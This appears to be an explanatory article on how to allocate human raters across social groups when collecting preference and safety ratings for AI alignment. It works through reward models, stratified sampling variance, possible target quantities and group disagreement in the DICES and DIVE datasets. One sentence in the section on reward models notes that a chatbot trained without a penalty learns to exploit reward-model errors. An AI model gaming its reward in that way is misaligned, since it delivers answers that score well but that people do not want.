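# Optimal allocation of human raters across social groups when collecting alignment data

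## How human ratings are used in alignment, and the sampling terms needed

Companies that develop AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs. They use these judgements to train a model to give some answers and avoid others, and later to test it. This work is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. People from different social groups often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, or which of two answers is better, so the outcome depends partly on who does the judging. Survey statisticians have long had to decide how many people to interview from each part of a population on a limited budget. Their methods, called optimal allocation, also apply to hiring people to judge AI outputs.

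A *rater* here is a person paid to do this judging. An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a conversation, an image or a pair of answers, and a *rating* is one rater's judgement of one item.

### Two kinds of rating

In a safety rating, the rater reads an item and marks it as safe or unsafe, sometimes adding a severity level or a reason. A rating of "unsafe" is a *flag*. Suppose a chatbot recommends a very strict diet to someone who wants to lose weight quickly. One rater may flag the advice as dangerous, while another sees nothing unusual.

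In a preference rating, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Developers like comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A rater's background probably matters little for a question about who holds an office, but it can matter a good deal when the answers are about religion or contain a joke about an ethnic group.

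### From ratings to a model

Preference ratings most often enter training through a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which dates from the 1950s. If the two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

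Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards matter, since adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers with a higher average reward. Liu and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its version before this stage. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to learn answers that exploit the reward model's errors instead of answers that people would like.

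The formula has no term for the rater, so the fitted rewards depend on the mix of raters. Suppose a reward model is flexible enough to fit a single pair of answers exactly, and that 80% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer 1. If half the ratings come from each group, 60% of all ratings favour answer 1, and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If three quarters of the ratings come from the first group, 70% favour answer 1 and the gap is about 0.85. The gap more than doubles even though neither group's preferences have changed. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs with shared parameters, so the mix of raters affects any one pair less directly, but it enters the calculation in the same way.

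Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, the developer trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula but replaces the reward with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the new version of the chatbot divided by its probability under the old one. Training therefore raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The mix of raters can influence the result just as it can with a separate reward model.

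Developers often use safety ratings to train a *safety classifier*, a model that estimates how likely a text or image is to be unsafe. They use classifiers to block outputs and to filter training data. Before training one, they have to combine several ratings of each item into a label. If 30 of 100 raters flag an item, a majority vote labels it safe and discards the 30 flags, while a label of 0.30 records the share of raters who flagged it.

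Ratings of either kind can also form an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of items on which developers compare models or classifiers. Developers treat these ratings as the correct answers, so if the ratings do not reflect what people think, a model can score well by reproducing the error.

### Who the raters are

Developers usually find raters through intermediaries. SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, distinguishes workers employed by outsourcing firms from those who find tasks on crowdwork platforms. Its recent examples include staff at GlobalLogic who worked on Google's Gemini models and staff at Covalen in Dublin whose services for Meta include AI training. The American trade union CWA describes long chains of suppliers and platforms between large technology companies and the people who do the work, so the researcher who designs a rating task may be several contracts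 away from the rater.

*A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) reports a survey of 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviews with 16. Many knew little about their raters, because a third party recruited them and because legal limits and privacy concerns made it hard to ask them. Practitioners often chose raters by language or location as proxies for background. These findings predate most of today's systems, and more recent public documents show little about how much practice has changed.

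*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, is the broadest check on disclosure by developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 12 of them about how the company acquired its data. The average company met 31% of those 12, while Google met 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. One indicator requires a company to disclose the pay of the people who produce its data, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and the labour protections in place. It doesn't cover their age, sex, ethnicity, religion or politics, so even a full score would leave out most of the information needed to study rater allocation. IBM got a full score on data acquisition. It met the requirement on instructions to data workers because it had created no new human-generated data for its Granite 3.3 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency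 Report*, one of the company files behind the index.

The files on three companies that do use human data contain little about raters. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's published document on the model's training and testing. Workers on "data work platforms" took part in preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic has published wellbeing standards for the vendors but treats the vendors' names and other details as proprietary. An online reference page, *Anthropic*, lists the same three tasks in its summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

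Google confirmed that it used human preference data for Gemini 2.5. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google declined to name the sources, saying that such detail could help attackers. Google pointed instead to general guidelines for buying data work, which include paying above the local living wage and identifying "appropriate workers for the desired task". It did not explain who counted as appropriate for Gemini.

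Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* briefly mentions "human trainers" for OpenAI's o3, but lists the sources of human data, the instructions and the working conditions as "Not disclosed". OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), prepared under the European Union's AI Act and last updated on 30 July 2026, mentions data that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not describe the social make-up of those people. An outsider therefore cannot work out from these documents what share of the ratings behind Claude, Gemini or GPT came from any social group, though the companies may hold such records privately.

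Academic researchers disclose more, though not much more on this point. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged data, from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how the researchers had recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They often left out social background. In a smaller set of 72 tasks that the team coded by hand, the papers never mentioned political orientation. Studies that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. This matters because a claim that one model is better than another may rest entirely on those people's judgements.

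### The choice to make

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many raters to take from each group and which items each rater should see. More ratings from a small group make estimates of its judgments more precise but leave less money for ratings from other groups. With more ratings per item, the developer can assess each item more reliably but can cover fewer items. The number of raters from each group matters mainly because groups judge many items differently. The best choice also depends on the purpose of the ratings, because a design that estimates a whole country's opinion well may be poor at finding harms that only a few people notice.

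To compare designs, the developer needs a *target quantity*, the number that the ratings should estimate. In most calculations below, this is the share of a population that would flag a given item.

### Sampling terms

The *population* is everyone the estimate should describe, such as the 40 million adults of one country. A *sample* is the part of the population that gives ratings, such as 400 of those adults. *Strata* (singular *stratum*) are non-overlapping groups that together make up the population, such as adults under 40 and adults aged 40 or over. Developers draw their samples from a *rater pool*, the people available to rate, which may differ greatly from the population.

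*Variance* is a measure of spread, equal to the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. If 20% of people would flag an item, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. For any yes-or-no rating, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who would flag the item. It is largest, at 0.25, when opinion splits evenly, and zero when everyone agrees.

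The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. It is the square root of the estimate's variance. For the mean rating of n randomly chosen people, that variance is the population variance divided by n. With 400 raters and a population variance of 0.16, the variance of the mean is 0.0004, so the standard error is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Halving it to 1 point takes four times as many raters, or 1,600.

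*Bias* is the part of the error that does not average out, however often the developer repeats the exercise. Suppose the pool consists entirely of students, 26% of whom would flag the item, compared with 20% of the population. The estimate is then 6 points too high on average, whether the developer samples 400 students or 40,000. The larger sample has a smaller standard error, so its estimate looks precise despite the bias.

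### The variance of a stratified estimate

In a stratified design, the developer samples each group separately, works out the share of flags within each, and averages these shares using the groups' shares of the population. Write Wₕ for the population share of group h, Sₕ² for the variance of ratings within it, and nₕ for the number of ratings from it. Then

variance of the stratified mean = the sum over all groups of Wₕ² × Sₕ² ÷ nₕ.

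The mean of nₕ random ratings from group h has variance Sₕ² ÷ nₕ. Multiplying that mean by the constant Wₕ multiplies its variance by Wₕ². Because the samples from different groups are independent, the variance of the sum of these weighted means is the sum of their variances, Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ nₕ.

Suppose two strata each make up half of the population, and 20% of people in one and 40% in the other would flag an item. The within-group variances are 0.16 and 0.24. With 200 ratings from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is 0.25 × 0.16 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.24 ÷ 200 = 0.0005, and the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points.

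The only part of the formula that a developer can choose is nₕ, the number of raters from each group, because the population shares and the spread of opinion are properties of the population. The formula includes disagreement within each group but does not directly include disagreement between groups, because the weights already fix how much each group counts. It assumes that the population shares are known and that each group's raters are a random sample of that group, small compared with its size. A commercial rater pool may not meet these conditions. If the available members of a group are unusual for that group, the estimate has a bias that the formula leaves out.

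### A three-group example

Later calculations use one invented population of three groups, A, B and C, whose members differ in how readily they would flag a certain item.

| Group | Share of the population | Share of the group that would flag the item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 50% |

In the whole population, 15% of people would flag the item. The developer does not know this figure and wants to estimate it with a budget of 1,000 ratings of the item, each from a different person.

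## What the ratings are supposed to measure

If all 1,000 ratings in the three-group example came from group C, the developer would know C's flag rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but would know nothing about the other 95% of the population. A sample proportional to the population would estimate the overall flag rate well, but it would include only 50 members of C and estimate their rate with a standard error of about 7 points. An allocation can only be optimal for a particular target quantity, and the choice of target depends on why the raters' opinions should count.

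A model can accurately estimate a whole population's preferences while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. Option A appeals to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

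### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for listening to raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who do not have time to judge every item. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule anyone who does not. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. A developer with this aim has no reason to balance social groups and may even do best with raters who resemble its staff.

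Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack. To check whether a medication dose is correct, the developer needs people with medical knowledge, whatever group they belong to. To learn what a community finds offensive, the developer would naturally use a sample that mirrors the community. For the harder case of harm, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. If harm is a fact to be discovered, and people in different positions notice different harms, the developer needs a wide range of raters more than it needs the right proportions of each group.

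Under the authority view, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, as a "mini-legislature" for the public. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers agree to be bound by the raters' decisions. A developer that dismisses raters for disagreeing with its staff violates both requirements.

The role also determines how to check and combine the ratings. High agreement between raters is evidence of quality if they are all trying to reproduce the designers' opinion or establish a fact, but it is little evidence of quality if they are reporting the views of a divided community. In that case, a developer that removes raters who disagree with the others will lose part of what it set out to measure. A majority vote can be adequate for a factual question, but for community views the developer should keep the share of raters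 who flagged the item.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split the rating task into dimensions and to recruit, instruct and check raters separately for each. He would leave tone largely to the designers, treat factual accuracy as a matter of evidence, and consult community standards on offensiveness. He would give authority to the public on political controversies, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a factual question, but he thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input. The split would also help with allocation, because a developer could pay for balanced groups only on the dimensions where group views matter. The developer would still have to decide how much each dimension counts when an answer is accurate but offensive. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such weights, and that developers can ask whether designers,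 experts or representatives should set them. This is fair, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be, which is the hardest choice.

### Four target quantities

Here pₕ is the share of group h that would flag an item, and Wₕ is, as before, the group's share of the population. The item from the three-group example has four different scores.

| Target quantity | Definition | Value | Possible rule | Result |
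|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | Sum over all groups of Wₕ × pₕ | 15% | Remove if more than half would flag it | Keep |
| Vector of group means | The list (p_A, p_B, p_C) | (10%, 30%, 50%) | None until the developer decides how to combine the groups | Open |
| Rating of the most critical group | The largest pₕ | 50% | Remove if at least half would flag it | Remove |
| Whether any group sees a serious harm | "Yes" if, in at least one group, the share who see a serious harm reaches a threshold t | "Yes" for t = 40% | Remove if "yes" | Remove |

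The last row assumes that everyone who flags the item considers the harm serious. If only 20% of C considered it serious, the answer would change to "no", although C's flag rate would still be 50%. A developer with this target must therefore ask about severity. It can also stop collecting ratings early on clear cases, because it only needs to know which side of the threshold each group falls on.

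The population mean does not depend on how the developer divides people into groups, but the other three quantities do. Suppose 70% of one half of group C would flag the item, and 30% of the other half would. If the developer treats the halves as separate groups, the mean stays at 15%, but the rating of the most critical group rises from 50% to 70%. A developer could therefore make almost any item look alarming by dividing people finely enough, even without sampling error, which can make some small groups look more critical than they are.

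Coyne's roles for raters narrow the choice of target. If raters provide evidence about community views, the likely target is the population mean, or the group means if the developer serves the groups separately. If they look for harms that outsiders miss, it is likely the yes-or-no question. If they extend the designers' judgement, that judgement is the target and none of the four applies. If they have authority, the target depends on the voting rule. A majority vote of the whole population uses the mean, while a veto for every group uses the maximum.

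### The case for a representative sample

Some developers and researchers hope that a representative sample will not only improve accuracy but also make the system's behaviour legitimate, meaning that people who dislike the result still have reason to accept it. The argument has three steps, each open to objection: people affected by a system should have a say in how it behaves, a random sample of them gives them that say, and a sample that matches the population's demographics does so too.

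Political theorists call the opening claim the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and then listed its awkward consequences. If people's influence should depend on how much a decision affects them, people who pay more tax might deserve more votes, and Latin Americans might deserve a vote in US elections.

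Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, accept that people should have more influence over decisions that affect them more. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who do not. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so weighting gives each person what matters most to them. Applied to rating, this reasoning undercuts proportional sampling. If an item is a joke about group C, and each member of C has ten times as much at stake as anyone else, weighting by stakes raises the overall flag rate from 15% to about 26%. Angell and Huseby reject Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's view that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them, but even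 on that view members of C could concentrate their influence on items about C. The practical difficulty is that someone has to measure the stakes, and a developer that does so item by item has wide discretion over the result.

A more basic question is why affected people, rather than experts in ethics, should decide. One answer is that a system built on other people's values coerces its users. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat, and argue that a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop, is not being coerced. The coercion argument works only if users are coerced, the coercion is unjustified, a democratic procedure would justify it, and experts cannot avoid or justify it themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four conditions.

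Another argument for voting is that crowds get better answers. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But real voters influence one another, and the theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. This second assumption is a problem for anyone who wants a vote because people disagree about whether a correct answer exists.

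The argument that a representative sample gives affected people a say is weaker still. Most of them are never sampled, so the developer hears from someone else in their place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Hanna Pitkin's objection that representation by resemblance leaves no room for accountability. People can vote out a politician who ignores them, but they have no such power over a rater. The developer also chooses the items, writes the instructions and combines the answers. Coyne points out that a company could set up an independent body and keep its distance, as governments do with independent agencies. Without such a commitment, the company can ignore a representative sample's answers as freely as it could ignore an opinion poll.

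In practice developers rarely have a random sample, so they match raters to the population on traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses panels drawn by lot to meet quotas on such traits, acknowledges that the quotas are "imperfect proxies for values" and may miss important viewpoints. The political theorist Iris Marion Young similarly argued that a Latino legislator may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. The relevant trait can also vary by item. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked 30 online workers to judge the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their identity had mattered. The parts they named changed with the text, which a fixed demographic label cannot capture, but a qualitative study this small cannot establish how common such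 changes are.

Group averages can differ sharply even when group membership hardly helps to predict any individual's rating. Two modelling studies seem to strengthen the objection, but their results concern individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that information about raters' social groups did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would rate toxic content. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports much the same for language models given raters' age, gender, race and education, while training on a person's own earlier ratings helped considerably more. In the three-group example, guessing "no flag" for everybody is right 85% of the time. Knowing each rater's group cannot improve on that, because no more than half of any group would flag the item, yet C's flag rate is five times A's. Demographic matching can therefore correct an estimate of what a population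 thinks, provided that the chosen traits are related to the ratings, but this does not mean that a rater speaks for their group.

The political theorist Anne Phillips makes the best remaining argument for including particular groups, which is that members of excluded groups raise overlooked interests. Jane Mansbridge, another theorist, limits the argument to conditions such as mistrust between groups or interests that people have not yet fully put into words. Both arguments apply fairly well to safety rating. They support recruiting enough raters from a small group to notice what others miss, which may be many more than the group's share of the population would give it.

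### Which population

A group's share of the population depends on which population the developer means. Candidates include the system's users, the citizens of one country, everyone the system affects, and the people an item is about. In the three-group example, suppose that A, B and C make up 60%, 15% and 25% of users. The mean flag rate among users is then 23%, compared with 15% in the whole population. If the item is about C and only C's view counts, the rate is 50%.

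Users are the easiest to reach and have a direct interest in how the product works. But a person whom a chatbot insults or describes falsely may never have used it, and people who find it offensive may have stopped using it, so a survey of current users leaves out some of its strongest critics. The citizens of one country are a convenient choice because a census counts them, and a government may care about them in particular. But if a chatbot has users in many countries, this choice leaves out most of the people it affects. "Everyone affected" has the strongest moral appeal but is the hardest group to define. Fung and Gray describe definitions that range from anyone whose interests a decision might possibly affect to only those whose fundamental interests are at stake. A vote cannot settle who counts as affected, because someone must first decide who may vote.

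Sometimes the obvious population to measure is the people an item is about. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that asked women journalists to rate harassment aimed at women journalists. The population can then change from one item to the next, so the developer needs a way to decide whom each item concerns before assigning raters. A joke may target several groups at once, or one the developer has never recorded. For a general-purpose chatbot, a sensible compromise is to name a broad population for the overall estimate and add raters from the groups concerned on items that clearly target them.

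### Personal views and written policies

Everything so far assumes that raters give their own opinions, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive rating. In prescriptive rating, raters apply a written policy whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ratings, while a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive ones.

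To show the difference, the team randomly divided 60 raters into three sets of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. The first set said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

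| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. This suggests why the mix of social groups matters much less in prescriptive rating, although the experiment did not compare groups. If between 92% and 96% of each group would flag an item under a clear policy, no mix of groups can move the overall rate outside that range. For personal opinions in the three-group example, the overall rate could fall anywhere from 10% to 50%. With prescriptive rating, the developer can therefore choose raters for skill and cost, and spend more on training them.

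Raters' backgrounds still have some influence. Röttger and colleagues note that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement, and recommend a diverse set of raters even for prescriptive work. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, also examines how social context affects raters' judgements.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. It fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings to see what led that person to flag a conversation. Some raters flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Better training can correct that mistake. Others flagged responses in which the chatbot changed the subject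 instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly cover. The developer could rewrite the policy, but would have to decide whether changing the subject is acceptable, and people with different values may disagree about that.

Asking only factual questions and letting a computer apply the rule does not avoid the problem. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with invented rules, including a dress code and a school meal policy. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. (The paper calls the factual questions "descriptive", in a different sense from Röttger's.) Each of the four sets contained 2,000 items, and 20 raters answered each version of the question for each item. The factual answers implied more violations than the direct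 judgements did, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. A change of wording can thus shift ratings as much as many group differences do, so a developer should compare groups only on identical questions.

Prescriptive rating also leaves open who writes the policy. If a small team of designers writes it, their values shape every rating, however diverse the raters are. A developer that wants the public to influence a prescriptive system should therefore consult a representative sample about the rules and employ trained raters to apply them. Coyne describes a similar arrangement, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative selects the principles and a language model applies them to individual answers.

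## Which social groups to use as strata, and how far their ratings differ

A developer that wants people's own opinions has to divide the population into groups before deciding how many raters to take from each. Age, sex and ethnicity are the usual choices, partly because recruitment platforms already record them, but these traits may not separate people who would flag an item from people who wouldn't.

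Strata help most when ratings differ a lot between them and little within them. The developer must also know which stratum each rater belongs to and what share of the population each stratum makes up, because the stratified estimate weights each group's flag rate by that share. Many traits fail at least one of these requirements. Left-handedness is easy to observe and its frequency is well known, but there is little reason to think left-handed people judge chatbots differently. Having been stalked probably changes how a person reads a threatening message, but a developer may be unwilling to ask about it and would struggle to find out how common it is.

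### Variance between and within groups

The variance of ratings in a population splits exactly into two parts. Write p for the population's flag rate and S² for its variance. Then

S² = Σ WₕSₕ² + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)².

The first sum is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance between groups. The variance splits this way because the difference between a rating and the population mean equals the difference between the rating and its group's mean plus the difference between that group's mean and the population mean. Squaring this expression produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences between ratings and their group's mean cancel within each group.

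For the three-group example, the parts are as follows.

| Group | Within-group part | Between-group part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.0720 | 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0020 |
| B | 0.15 × 0.21 = 0.0315 | 0.15 × 0.15² = 0.0034 |
| C | 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 0.35² = 0.0061 |
| Total | 0.1160 | 0.0115 |

The two totals add up to 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, as they should. Group C makes up only 5% of the population but accounts for more than half of the between-group total.

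With a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the variance of the estimated flag rate is 0.1275 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001275. Under proportional allocation, nₕ = Wₕ × n, so each term Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ nₕ in the stratified formula becomes WₕSₕ² ÷ n. The sum is the within-group part divided by n, or 0.000116. Proportional stratification therefore removes exactly the between-group part, here about 9% of the variance. The standard error falls from 1.13 to 1.08 percentage points, and about 910 stratified ratings give the same precision as 1,000 unstratified ones.

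The gain from stratifying is modest because it depends on the squared differences between groups. Suppose two groups each make up half of a population, and 30% of one and 40% of the other would flag an item. The between-group variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, about 1% of the total variance of 0.2275, so stratifying hardly improves precision.

An unbalanced pool causes far more error, because the bias is proportional to the difference between groups rather than to its square. If 80% of raters come from the group with the lower rate, the expected estimate is 32% instead of 35%. This 3-point error is twice the standard error of a sample of 1,000, and hiring more raters from the same pool won't reduce it. Groups that differ by 10 points are therefore worth tracking, even though the difference explains about 1% of the variance.

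### DICES and DIVE

Two public datasets from Google researchers were designed for comparing groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the smaller part, DICES-350, every rater judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations counts as a flag. The team aimed for 120 US raters, ten for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. It recruited 123 and later removed 19 for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

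| Group in DICES-350 | Recruited | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 49 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 27 | 13% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |

The final pool is fairly well balanced by ethnicity but not by age, since nearly half of its members are Gen Z. The quality check removed men almost three times as often as women. A developer that sets quotas should therefore recruit spare raters in each group and recount the groups after the quality check.

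The larger part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings on 24 questions. It had 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, but the team removed 13 of these raters. Each rater saw only some of the conversations. DICES-990 is better for comparing the two countries than for comparing ethnic groups.

DIVE applies a similar idea to images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to get 30 combinations, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful the image was to them and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it. The main analysis covers 31,980 responses from the 637 people who passed attention checks.

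Disagreement is probably larger in both datasets than it would be on ordinary outputs, because the DICES conversations are deliberately provocative and Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that had divided trained raters. The equal group sizes also match any real population poorly. Both datasets are much better evidence about differences between groups than about what Americans, or users, think overall.

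### Differences in average ratings

Among the 104 raters kept in DICES-350, Asian raters flagged 39.1% of conversations, White raters 28.7% and everyone else 33.9%. After adjustment for individual raters and conversations, the difference between Asian and White raters is statistically significant (p = 0.025), while differences by age and gender are not. Based on these three rates and the groups' shares of the pool, differences between the groups account for about 0.0012 of the total variance of 0.223, or roughly half of one percent, so stratifying by these groups would barely improve the precision of an estimate of the average flag rate.

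*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and 101,286 ratings. Its Bayesian multilevel model estimates a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation alongside the effects of group membership. Ethnicity had no clear effect on its own, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to flag a conversation. A single "Asian" stratum would hide the difference between these two groups.

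Homan and colleagues call their result for age strong and robust, but they describe its direction inconsistently. In one passage they write that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger raters flagged more. A developer therefore cannot tell from this analysis which age group is more critical.

Another way to compare groups is by how much their members agree. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a higher value means that members agree more with one another. For a single item and two groups with flag rates p₁ and p₂, the disagreement rate between groups exceeds the average rate within groups by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². For groups A and B in the three-group example,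 the rate is 34% between groups and averages 30% within them, and the difference of 4 points is (0.3 − 0.1)².

Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the DICES-350 raters and recalculated the index to see whether each value could be due to chance. Grouping raters by age or gender alone gave no significant results. Among groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, White men had the highest index, 1.262, which was the only one to remain significant after correction for the number of tests. However, it comes from only nine people, who gave nearly three "safe" ratings for every "unsafe" one. Asian women had the lowest index among the groups that were significant before that correction, 0.540, meaning that they agreed more with outsiders than with one another. This could be because the category mixes South and East Asian women, though the test did not check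 this.

White men have an index of only 1.02 in DIVE, whereas Black raters stand out with 1.12 overall and 1.39 among Gen Z. People may divide differently over images than over chatbot conversations, or the result from nine men may have been partly luck. Either way, a developer should not assume that the groups that stand out in one dataset will also stand out in another task.

Average scores in DIVE also differ between groups, though the groups' scores overlap heavily. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the project, reports mean scores for harm to oneself on a scale from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.2 and White raters 0.77. The probability that a woman scores an image higher than a man does is only about 0.55, where 0.50 would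 mean no difference. The corresponding figure is 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for Gen Z and Gen X. When raters estimate harm to others, the differences are smaller, with probabilities of 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. A developer that wants to measure differences in personal reactions should therefore ask raters about harm to themselves rather than harm to others.

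### The dispute over how much demographics explain

Rastogi and colleagues call demographic traits a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints on image safety, but researchers who try to predict individual ratings have found them much less useful. *Beyond Demographics* combined five datasets, including DICES-350, for a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. Demographic traits barely improved its language model's predictions for people it had not seen in training. They did help with people it had already seen, but mainly with those whose combination of traits was unique, so the model could use the combination to identify them.

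Later work points the same way. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 rater traits and more than 300 text features. For two of the datasets, which cover offensive comments and hate speech, they found no clear effect of any rater trait by itself, but they did find effects of traits in combination with content. In the data on offensive comments, for example, hateful words made more difference to older raters' judgements than to younger ones'. Their method deliberately pulls small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a missing effect could still be real. The patterns also vary considerably from one dataset to another.

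*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also citing earlier research, reports that the effect of identity depends on the task, and that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that demographic traits hardly predict how inconsistent a rater is in two datasets, including PRISM.

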